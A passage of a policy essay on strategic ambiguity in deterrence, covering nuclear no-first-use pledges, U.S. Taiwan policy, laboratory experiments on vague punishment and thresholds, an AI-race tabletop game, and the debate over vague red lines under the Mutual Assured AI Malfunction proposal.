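Both arguments assume that other governments believe what Washington says. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, tested this on the pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. They found that adversaries believed a pledge only if political relations were already fairly good or the state had no ability to strike first. This weakens the case for a pledge, because supporters most need it to work between hostile powers. A rival that plans for the worst would still have to treat a first strike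 as possible, since the other state could break its pledge within an hour.

Sagan proposes that the United States promise a certain and devastating conventional response to chemical or biological attack, and say as little as possible about nuclear weapons. He concedes that this would give up some deterrence.

### Taiwan and its two audiences

American vagueness over Taiwan began in 1954, when Communist forces shelled Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. As Benson recounts, the United States then signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, plus "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called this "deterrence by uncertainty". He wanted to discourage an attack on the offshore islands without letting Chiang use them to drag the United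 States into a war with China. Schelling thought the loophole weakened the threat.

The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed that year, calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force a matter of "grave concern". Under the act, American policy is to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons and keep the capacity to resist force, but the president and Congress decide the response, so it is now unclear whether the United States would defend Taiwan itself.

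*'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kuo, 2023) describes the usual rationale for the policy as "dual deterrence". The chance that the United States would intervene deters Beijing from invading, and the chance that it would stay out deters Taipei from declaring independence. Stanca and Porcellacchia modelled this situation, in which each side plans for the U.S. response it fears.

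Several presidents have blurred the policy. George W. Bush said in 2001 that he would do whatever it took to help Taiwan defend itself. Joe Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend it, and each time his officials insisted that the policy had not changed. Critics feared that such remarks would encourage Taipei to pursue independence, Illinois State University reported when its political scientist T. Y. Wang published a paper on the subject.

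Under Donald Trump the doubt is more in the opposite direction. After his May 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) described American policy as "in flux". The two leaders met again at the White House in late September, and the next day the American ambassador in Beijing said that Taiwan policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Chew's *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two leaders did not discuss the island in detail and that Beijing was increasing its pressure on Taipei. In October, Brookings' *Repairing America's signaling on Taiwan* (2026) urged American leaders to adopt a consistent posture. Pacific Forum's *US midterms weaken Trump and strengthen Taiwan's hand* (2026) was more hopeful after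 the November elections.

In late 2026, the formula is the same, but fewer people trust it to describe what the president would do. A greater chance that Washington would stay out would not change the decision of a maxmin government in Beijing as long as full intervention remains possible, but it would make an attack more tempting to a government that acts on its best guess.

### What surveys in Taiwan can show

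One argument for ambiguity is that a clear American promise would make people in Taiwan overconfident and more eager for independence. If that is true, polls there should show some sign of it.

Wang (2025), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity*, examines this argument with two decades of Taiwanese survey data, including Duke University's *Taiwan National Security Survey*. Wang concludes that ambiguity remains crucial to peace in the strait, but that China's growing ambition to change the status quo calls for a policy somewhere between ambiguity and full clarity. The data can help track opinion as China grew stronger, but they are less useful for predicting the effect of a US guarantee, because Washington never formally gave one in those years. The surveys also can't show whether Beijing was deterred, and they measure the opinions of citizens rather than those of the politicians who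 would decide whether to declare independence.

IntelliNews' *Taiwanese prefer peace over outright independence, study shows* reports on an experiment that presented respondents with different American positions and Chinese actions. In scenarios where China applied military pressure short of war, a clearer American commitment raised support for formal independence, as defenders of ambiguity would predict. In scenarios where China attacked, support was higher under ambiguity than when the United States either promised to defend Taiwan or declared that it would stay out. *Taiwanese public opinion on the Chinese and US military presence* describes an earlier experiment, from October and November 2020, in which evidence of American forces near Taiwan raised support for independence, while evidence of Chinese forces had less effect. If that finding holds, visible American support may embolden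 people even when the official policy is vague.

These shifts in opinion may matter little in practice. IGCC's *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself* finds that Taiwan's citizens wanted to keep the status quo across several survey waves, and it finds little reason to think their government would defy them.

A firm promise might also lead Taiwan to put less effort into its own defence. An Academia Sinica poll that the Taipei Times (2026) reported in March found that 58.7 per cent of respondents would resist a Chinese invasion "at all costs" even if the United States sent no forces, and 56.5 per cent would if it did. Expecting help apparently makes little difference to people's stated resolve. However, people can state resolve without acting on it, and the formal model concerns spending on weapons. The public doesn't seem to be planning for abandonment, since more than half of respondents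 in Stanford APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* expected the United States to use force in Taiwan's defence.

Defense Priorities surveyed 51 experts in early 2025, found wide disagreement about how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan, and took this as a sign that ambiguity was working. But disagreement among experts is poor evidence of doubt in Beijing, and nobody can poll the Chinese leadership. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs. Clarity* claims that everyone, including China, already assumes the United States would fight. Even if China does assume this, outsiders can't tell whether its generals consider American intervention likely or are planning for the worst.

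### Clarity, conditions and July 1914

Advocates of clarity say that the policy no longer suits the circumstances. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* notes that relations between Washington and Beijing have turned from a fragile partnership into hostile rivalry. ChinaTalk adds that China's forces are far stronger than they were, and that Taiwan's leaders might move towards independence if they lost faith in American help. Ambiguity would then cause the move it was meant to prevent.

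The counterargument is that an opponent can learn from a published line how far it can go. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, a student debate in February 2026, pointed out that a blockade or cyberattack could kill many people without crossing a line drawn at invasion. They discussed pairing a firm promise to resist an invasion with vagueness about lesser actions.

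Another compromise attaches conditions to the promise. Under "dual clarity", the United States would defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack but not if Taiwan declared independence. According to UNLV, where Austin Horng-En Wang teaches, a survey experiment by Wang and others found that dual clarity would affect Taiwanese respondents much as ambiguity does, but with less uncertainty. Conditions are common in practice. Benson counts 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that were meant to deter attacks on a partner. Of these, 139 promised help only if an outsider started the war, 74 promised it regardless, and 46 left open whether they would help.

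Britain's conduct in July 1914 is the standard example of the danger of vagueness. Critics of Edward Grey say it misled both camps, with Germany and Austria hoping Britain would stay out of the war while France and Russia hoped it would come in. If the critics are right, each side planned for the British decision it wanted rather than the one it feared.

There are good reasons to doubt that a clear statement would have prevented the war. Much of the British cabinet opposed intervention until the first days of August, so Grey could not honestly have promised it. His warning to the German ambassador on 29 July did lead the German chancellor to urge restraint on Austria, which suggests that an earlier warning might have helped. But by then Austria had declared war on Serbia, and German generals did not expect Britain's small army to save France. A firm guarantee might also have made France and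 Russia less willing to compromise.

Critics similarly argued that mixed American signals in 1990 had invited Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The captured files do not support them. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, Iraqi military intelligence reported a week before the invasion that Washington had said it would intervene if Kuwait faced a serious threat. Saddam invaded anyway because he thought that debt, low oil prices and an American conspiracy would otherwise destroy his regime, so a clearer warning might not have stopped him.

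### What AI rivals may lack

In these cases rivals could compare a state's words with its visible military forces. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, examines a claim that Russia made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. He judges that most were frightening allusions or gestures without any change in nuclear readiness. In the autumn of 2022, however, public and secret evidence suggested that Russian commanders were preparing for possible nuclear use. An AI laboratory offers fewer outward signs, since a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model.

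An invasion of Taiwan would also be easy to recognise. Blockades are harder to classify, and biological attacks are harder still. Sagan warns that a biological attack could pass for a natural outbreak, or that the attacker could make it look like another country's work. Stealing model weights or quietly sabotaging a training run may resemble a biological attack more than an invasion, which would make it harder to set red lines for AI, whether vague or clear.

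Nuclear powers have also had decades to learn to read one another, and they still miss signals. In 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to press Moscow for help in Vietnam, with no apparent effect on the Soviet or Vietnamese government. During a crisis with India in 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme gave an Indian journalist a veiled warning meant for New Delhi. The warning arrived weeks late because the journalist was seeking a higher bid for the interview. AI rivals have much less shared experience, and some of the most important signals come from companies, which may send them without their governments' approval.

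## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Unlike historians, who can observe each crisis only once, experimenters can run the same decision many times, hide the odds from some players and compare their choices with those of players who know the odds. Most of these experiments concern speeding, tax or shared funds, and the sums at stake are small.

### Vague chances of punishment

In a speeding game at the University of California, Santa Barbara, 125 participants chose in each of 30 rounds whether to break a speed limit. Obeying paid $0.60, and speeding paid $1.00 minus any fine. Under one set of rules, a speeder had a 1 in 3 chance of a $0.90 fine, and under the other, a 2 in 3 chance of a $0.45 fine. The average fine was $0.30 under both, so speeding earned $0.70 on average. Players sped significantly less when they knew only that the two sets of rules were equally likely than when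 they knew which one applied, but they still sped in about 60 per cent of the rounds in which they did not know.

That vagueness was mild, because the players could have worked out that a speeder had an even chance of a fine. In *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, Barnum and Nagin (2021) let people form their own estimates. They recruited 1,147 American drivers online and showed them three 15-second videos of a car breaking a 70-mile-an-hour limit. The car's speed, the traffic and the news about police patrols varied. After each video, the drivers estimated the chance of a ticket, rated how unsure they were on a six-point scale, and gave the chance that they would drive that fast themselves.

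When drivers put the chance of a ticket at 18 per cent or less, each extra point of uncertainty about that estimate was associated with a fall of 3.4 percentage points in their intention to speed. For higher estimates, the fall was only 0.9 points. Barnum and Nagin describe this as a reversal, but in these figures the deterrent effect nearly disappears without changing sign. No driver risked a real ticket. The drivers also reported their own uncertainty, so some other trait of uncertain drivers might explain the result. News of heavier or lighter policing changed the drivers' estimates but had little effect on how uncertain they felt. A leader may likewise find it easier to change a rival's best guess than its confidence in that guess.

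A 1991 tax experiment by Casey and Scholz, which Barnum and Nagin summarise, found that vagueness about the chance of detection reduced cheating when that chance was around 10 per cent and increased it when the chance was around 90 per cent.

A rule that mixes hope with fear can explain this. In a model that Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014), in *Do Students Behave Like Real Taxpayers?*, apply to tax, a taxpayer gives some weight, δ, to the best and worst cases and the rest to a best guess, p, of the chance of an audit. If α is the share of δ that goes to the worst case, the taxpayer acts as if the chance of an audit were

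δα + (1 − δ)p.

If δ is 0.4 and α is 0.5, a best guess of 10 per cent counts as 26 per cent, so vagueness strengthens the deterrent, but a best guess of 90 per cent counts as 74 per cent, so vagueness weakens it. For a pure maxmin chooser, δ and α are both 1, and vagueness can never weaken a threat.

If governments behave like the people in these experiments, hinting at punishment for stealing model weights should work best when the thief thinks punishment is unlikely. A government may do better to state its threats plainly if rivals already believe them.

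In *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, by contrast, Salmon and Shniderman (2019) report an experiment framed as tax compliance that found at best weak evidence of ambiguity aversion and little reason to think that an authority could exploit it. Players responded much as standard theory predicts to changes in a known chance of punishment, but they barely responded to changes in an ambiguous one. That weak response is itself a drawback of vagueness, because tightening vague enforcement may do little to change behavior.

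Vagueness about the size of a penalty looks more promising. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* reports a card game in which players could gain by lying. Players who knew only the minimum or the maximum fine lied less than players with unambiguous information about the fines. Perhaps people who know less expect a larger fine, or perhaps those who dislike ambiguity assume that their own fine would be larger than the average offender's.

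An authority can also create uncertainty by making each potential offender's risk of punishment depend on what the others do. *Can strategic uncertainty help deter tax evasion?* reports an experiment in which taxpayers were told the maximum number of audits, so each one's chance of an audit depended on what the others declared. Compliance was higher under this rule than under a constant audit chance when the others' behaviour was hard to predict, and the same when it was easy to predict. A government able to act against only one or two AI developers could similarly announce that limit, leaving each developer to guess how many others would break the rules.

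Making a rule less clear can also backfire. In one criminal justice programme, officials relaxed a zero-tolerance rule on alcohol, which made punishment less certain. After 30 days, people under the looser rule were 27 to 28 percentage points more likely to have broken the programme's conditions. But the looser rule was also more lenient, so vagueness may not account for the whole increase.

### When the punisher chooses what to reveal

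In the experiments above, the odds came from the experimenters or from the players' own guesses. In a game at Purdue University, another player set the odds and decided whether to hide them. The 182 undergraduates played in pairs, one as an "officer" and the other as a "driver", although their instructions used neutral words. The officer divided monitoring between two roads, then revealed either the split or only the total. The driver could speed on either road or take a safe option whose value did not depend on the monitoring. In some rounds officers earned more by preventing speeding, and in others by catching speeders. Players earned about $25 on average.

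Hiding how monitoring was split between the two roads made drivers more cautious when there was little monitoring, but more willing to risk speeding when there was a lot. Officers who wanted to prevent speeding needed enough monitoring to make it not worth the risk on either road, so if they hid the split, they had to pay for more monitoring to get the same obedience. When these officers could choose, they revealed the split in 74 per cent of rounds.

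This game is fairly close to the choice an AI leader faces, and the player who wanted restraint usually did better by being open. The drivers' average behaviour has two possible explanations. Either each driver disliked unclear odds when speeding looked attractive and liked them when it looked unattractive, or some drivers were bold and others cautious throughout. If rivals also differ in this way, a vague threat could deter most of them but not the boldest.

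### Thresholds that nobody can locate

Several AI developers might need to hold back together without knowing how much restraint would be enough to avoid a disaster. Researchers studying climate change have explored this problem with games in which a group loses heavily if it does too little. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports that, in earlier work, uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding it destroyed cooperation. Theory also suggests a sharp dividing line between narrow ranges of possible thresholds, where groups should succeed, and wide ranges, where they should fail.

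Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, compared known and unknown odds. They put 180 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

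Each of the three treatments had ten groups. In the first, everyone knew that the threshold was €120. In the second, the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. The third used the same possible values, but a student in another room had decided how many of 52 balls to assign to each value, without knowing what the balls were for. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds, much as with Ellsberg's urns.

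| Result | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group total | €121.2 | €101.4 | €83.0 |
| Lowest and highest group totals | €120 and €126 | €58 and €122 | €26 and €118 |
| Groups that reached €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Groups that reached €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A known threshold makes it costly to rely on others to contribute. If everyone gives €20, each student keeps €20. If one student gives nothing while the others give €20, the fund stops at €100, below the threshold, and that student ends up with €4.

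When the odds are known, the group does best by raising €100, or about €17 each, which gives each student an expected payoff of about €12. But a student who gives nothing while the others pay their share can expect almost €18. The missing share lowers the chance of reaching the threshold only from 6 in 13 to 5 in 13, so each student is tempted to keep the money.

With unknown odds, a strict maxmin player, who plans for the worst case, would give nothing, because the student in the other room might have assigned all 52 balls to €240. Paying in would then only reduce what the player had left. Even the least generous group raised €26, so these students were not all that pessimistic.

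The results clearly show that an uncertain threshold reduces cooperation. The evidence that unknown odds reduce it more than known odds is weaker. After Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for each group's opening proposals and first-round payments, the gap between the two was about €11 and not statistically significant. With only ten groups per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

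Before they started, the students could also make non-binding proposals for the group total. These averaged between €121 and €125 in every treatment, regardless of what the groups later paid. With unknown odds, later payments correlated strongly with first-round payments but not significantly with the proposals. About 40 per cent of the students facing unknown odds said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 25 per cent under known odds and 3 per cent when the threshold was known. If AI developers are unsure how much caution is enough, an early and visible sacrifice by one of them may therefore encourage more restraint than a joint statement would.

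The climate negotiations that inspired these games have the same difficulty. Hurlstone, White and Newell point out in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* that the Paris Agreement's two benchmarks, 2°C and 1.5°C, reflect deep uncertainty about where dangerous warming begins. An AI laboratory that conceals how close its models have come to causing serious harm could leave other developers similarly uncertain and give them a similar excuse for doing less.

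### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Vagueness restrained many players in the punishment games but undermined restraint in the threshold games. In both, it probably made the choice with the uncertain payoff less attractive, as in the worst-case models. A driver who obeys the limit gets a dependable reward, but a student who pays into the fund may get nothing for the money.

An AI developer can easily face a vague threat of punishment and uncertainty about how much restraint would prevent a disaster at once. These experiments do not show which would have the stronger effect.

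The experiments also leave out the fear that the leader might overpower a rival that behaves well. The Purdue officer could do nothing to a driver who took the safe option, and players could not build weapons or attack one another in any of these games. The survey experiment in Taiwan on different American positions came closer to a military confrontation, but it measured support for independence rather than willingness to fight. The experiments therefore provide better evidence about vague red lines than about vague intentions or hidden capabilities.

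### Simulated AI races

Simulation games include these missing fears but give up the experimenter's control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to "radically transformative" AI. Participants play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. At least four of these actors usually compete for researchers, data and computing power while AI advances and crises interrupt their plans. The sessions took place from September 2020 to July 2024 and lasted four to five hours on average. An independent specialist then questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

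Players often hid what they were doing. Companies told governments they cared a lot about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down, which made trust difficult. Players also spied on one another often, and the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Secrecy may have encouraged this spying, but a stolen model is useful to the thief whether or not its owner was secretive.

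Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Patell and Guest fear this kind of preventive conflict. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so a team that attacked because it expected a single winner could have been wrong. After running these games, the facilitators were considerably more worried that competition over AI could lead directly to war.

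Good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. The facilitators came to believe that success depended on an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. With such an agreement in place, they became more accepting of the idea that China might "win". Their experience suggests that how the winner would treat the loser matters at least as much as who is ahead, and that a leader could make a race less dangerous by being clear about its intentions, even if it kept its capabilities secret.

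These games are not controlled tests of that idea, because nobody assigned some teams to be secretive and others to be open. They therefore can't show whether secrecy caused the spying and the attacks. The findings also depend on the memories of three people who helped run the game and then wrote about it. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules create conditions that resemble a race, so it is unsurprising that the players raced.

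A proper test would show every team's progress on a public scoreboard in a random half of the games, hide it in the rest, and compare how many games in each half ended in an attack. Even with 43 games, the test would detect only a large effect, because a difference of less than roughly 30 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

### Students, experts and governments

Students may react more strongly to vagueness than the people they represent in experiments. Choo and colleagues compared 200 students with 200 employees, whose income a third party reports to the tax authority, and 120 self-employed people, who report their own. Participants earned money by completing a task, then decided how much of it to declare for tax. The students complied least and responded most to changes in the rules, particularly to an unknown audit probability and to higher fines. The employees and self-employed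 people complied more and mostly ignored the changes.

When Choo and colleagues removed every reference to tax, audits and fines, average compliance fell by about half in all three groups. The taxpayers seem to have brought their habits into the experiment. Governments have habits too, and a laboratory game with neutral wording would miss their effects. A defence ministry that has spent decades preparing for the worst might react to a vague threat far more strongly than a student playing for €40, while a ministry used to empty threats might ignore it.

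Governments also have intelligence services, long deliberations and internal rivalries, which a student in a ten-round game does not. These could reduce the influence of any one person's dislike of unclear odds, or increase it if the most worried department can block a decision to hold back. Even the executives and trade union leaders in Machina and Siniscalchi's review were individuals rather than institutions.

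Expert players know more about AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that, over the years, participants arrived knowing more about its risks. But this knowledge doesn't tell players how a particular government thinks. The facilitators found that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. An American who plays a Chinese leader may therefore reveal more about what Americans expect from Beijing than about how Beijing would respond to a vague American threat.

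## The debate over vague red lines for advanced AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter states from racing to dominate AI with the threat that their projects would be sabotaged. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Critics soon asked how the threat could work if nobody could say exactly which projects would trigger it. Hendrycks replied that some vagueness could help.

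### What MAIM would deter

MAIM aims to stop any state from building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) while its rivals have nothing comparable. That state might dominate everyone else if it kept control of its system, and losing control would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond in steps, from covert interference in the project to open attacks and wider hostilities. Starting low on this escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down.

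The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is hard to miss. But under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival has superintelligence, so it must decide when a research project has become too dangerous.

The main example of a red line is the start of an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define this as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to the AI-assisted research laboratories already do. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He expects a recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and intervene.

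### Doubt about the line and doubt about the project

Here, the developer is the state with the AI project, and the watcher is the state that threatens to sabotage it. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each play both roles. The developer may not know where the watcher's red line is, and the watcher may not know how close the project is to crossing it. These two kinds of uncertainty can have opposite effects, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

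Suppose we measure progress by the share of a project's AI research that runs without people, and the project is at 45 per cent. The watcher has privately decided to act at 80 per cent, but has said so little that the developer thinks the line could be anywhere from 60 to 100. A maxmin developer, which plans for the worst case, stops short of 60 if it would much rather pause than suffer an attack. A developer that acts on the midpoint of the range continues almost to 80.

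Now suppose the watcher can't see the project clearly, and puts the chance that it has passed the line at somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent. If the watcher waits, it loses 100 if the project has passed the line and nothing if it hasn't. If it attacks, it loses 40 in either case. A watcher with a best guess of 30 per cent expects to lose 30 by waiting, which is less than 40, so it waits. A maxmin watcher plans for the worst case of 50 per cent, expects to lose 50 by waiting, and attacks, even though the project is only at 45.

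A vague red line can lead a pessimistic developer to stop early. If the developer hides its project, though, a pessimistic rival watching it may attack early. Fear of a mistaken attack also gives the developer less reason to stop, because it may expect to be attacked either way.

### The case against MAIM's red line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger of losing control of advanced AI, agrees that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. Three of the conditions concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

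MIRI argues that fully automated research is a poor line by these standards because it comes so late. By the time an observer was sure that a recursion had begun, there might be little time left to respond. Developers can also approach the line in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. Ordinary commercial progress moves a project closer even if its developers aren't trying to cross the line, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers themselves cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it, while a foreign government has to judge all this from a distance.

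*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it, but adds that states could improve both abilities.

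MIRI also thinks that deep uncertainty about AI could lead states to avoid a gamble whose odds they don't know, or to assume that their rival is hostile and take risks to prevent what looks like certain defeat. In the example above, the developer is cautious because it is unsure where the line is, while the watcher assumes the worst because it is unsure about the project. MIRI would reduce both kinds of uncertainty by drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor. This would delay some of the benefits of AI.

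In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are only rough guides to a rival's AI progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with less hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations with its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts, and a state monitoring its rivals has to follow many laboratories at once. Spying on them adds to the tension, since the same spies could be stealing secrets to speed up their own side's work.

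Arnold fears errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough. Each side could also attack first because it expects its rival to attack once the rival believes superintelligence is near. A precise red line would not solve this problem, because the governments in Arnold's scenarios misjudge the rival's project, not where the line is.

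The first Soviet nuclear test was easier to detect than the start of a recursion would be, because a recursion would probably leave no comparable physical trace. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters in the weeks after the test. Even then, some senior American officials did not want to believe the evidence.

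Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is partly right, since a government that has never heard of MAIM might still attack a project it fears. But the spiral Arnold describes depends on each side expecting an attack, and MAIM would make that expectation part of official policy.

A vague red line can't restrain a government that doesn't believe the line exists, and some critics doubt that a rival would take the threat seriously at all. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy note that governments regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. If China threatened to act, the United States might therefore think it was bluffing. *Against racing to AGI* adds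 that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word".

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr were among the earliest critics. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Because it would be so hard to tell when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Like Arnold, they base their argument on each side's uncertainty about the other's project, although they also see no obvious threshold at which to attack.

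Mazarr now argues that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so no single step will give one side the power to dominate. If so, a state has less reason to attack but also no natural place to draw a red line. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as the facts, and that a government that expects a sudden decisive advantage may still act on that belief.

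### Why ambiguity might be an asset

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the claim that MAIM lacks a red line, because they think a recursion would clearly justify a response. Some critics fear that a recursion would be over in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. In their view, deterrence means shaping how a rival sees its risks, and "ambiguity can be an asset" in doing so.

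One of their examples is the American power grid. US generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the grid. Their other example is law, where terms such as "reasonable" constrain people without defining exactly what they may do. They contrast this with tax law, which they describe as fragile because it relies on precise rules.

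The power grid is a weak parallel for AI. Everyone would notice a major blackout, so Washington can judge the damage after it happens, whereas an AI project could go from assisted to autonomous research without any outward sign. The grid may also have survived because a rival gains little from a blackout in peacetime. China has not caused one, but the vague threat did not stop it from preparing to. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that came to light in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years, as the technology theorist Eric Drexler recalls in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. With AI, MAIM has to deter rivals from quietly acquiring the ability in the first place.

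Vague legal terms work largely because courts apply them. A judge hears both sides and gives reasons, from which other people learn a little more about what the law allows. Under MAIM, the accuser would interpret the standard alone, using secret intelligence, and might have only one chance to get it right. The contrast with tax law is also doubtful, since American tax law lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, including a "reasonable" allowance for salaries.

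Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a better example, Russian incursions into NATO airspace. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure of going unpunished. Incursions, like AI projects, can grow gradually more threatening, and NATO can respond gradually too. But NATO can track aircraft on radar, and a vague line works better when both sides can see how close the rival has come to it. Arnold and MIRI doubt that governments can see this with AI.

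Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. This combines a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act forcefully enough to cause such a delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. In much of that 25 per cent, deterrence would have failed, because the delay would come from actual attacks rather than the threat of them.

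### Talking about the line

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that red lines can't be "arbitrarily vague". A rival would learn very little from a threat to sabotage any project that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people use the term for systems of very different ability. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks, in which each state explains how it would respond to particular developments.

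Such talks would have the drawback of letting a cautious developer go further. If they narrowed the developer's range in the example from 60–100 to 75–85, a maxmin developer that had stopped short of 60 could safely go on almost to 75. But a more optimistic developer that had expected the line at 90 would learn to stop sooner, which might prevent a war. Talks would therefore help most with optimistic rivals, which a vague line restrains least. They would do less to reduce the watcher's doubt unless the developer also let the watcher check what it was doing.

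If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja say, a state can use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. This fits poorly with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. A developer that doesn't know who interfered with its project, or takes the damage for a technical fault, can't learn where anyone's red line is. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development, but both sides kept going.

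### Is the waiting itself the danger?

MAIM's supporters want to delay superintelligence until states have better ways to check on one another, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long delay would be dangerous. Her chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities, intentions and thresholds. She expects all three uncertainties to make conflict more likely.

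Kreps bases her argument on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst and arm, and may even strike early. She points to the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. Uncertainty could be worse with AI, because there is no equivalent of counting missiles. Kreps therefore argues that moving to AGI quickly and openly might be safer than a long period of uncertainty. AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would read their actions in a crisis.

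This argument depends mostly on openness. Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of computing. That visibility would also make a slow approach to AGI much less ambiguous, and without it, moving faster would leave governments less time to correct their mistakes. Satellite photographs ended the missile-gap scare, which building missiles faster would not have done.

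Racing may also make openness less likely. Kreps acknowledges a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that doesn't. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If Brundage's estimate is closer, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and there is less to gain from hurrying through it.

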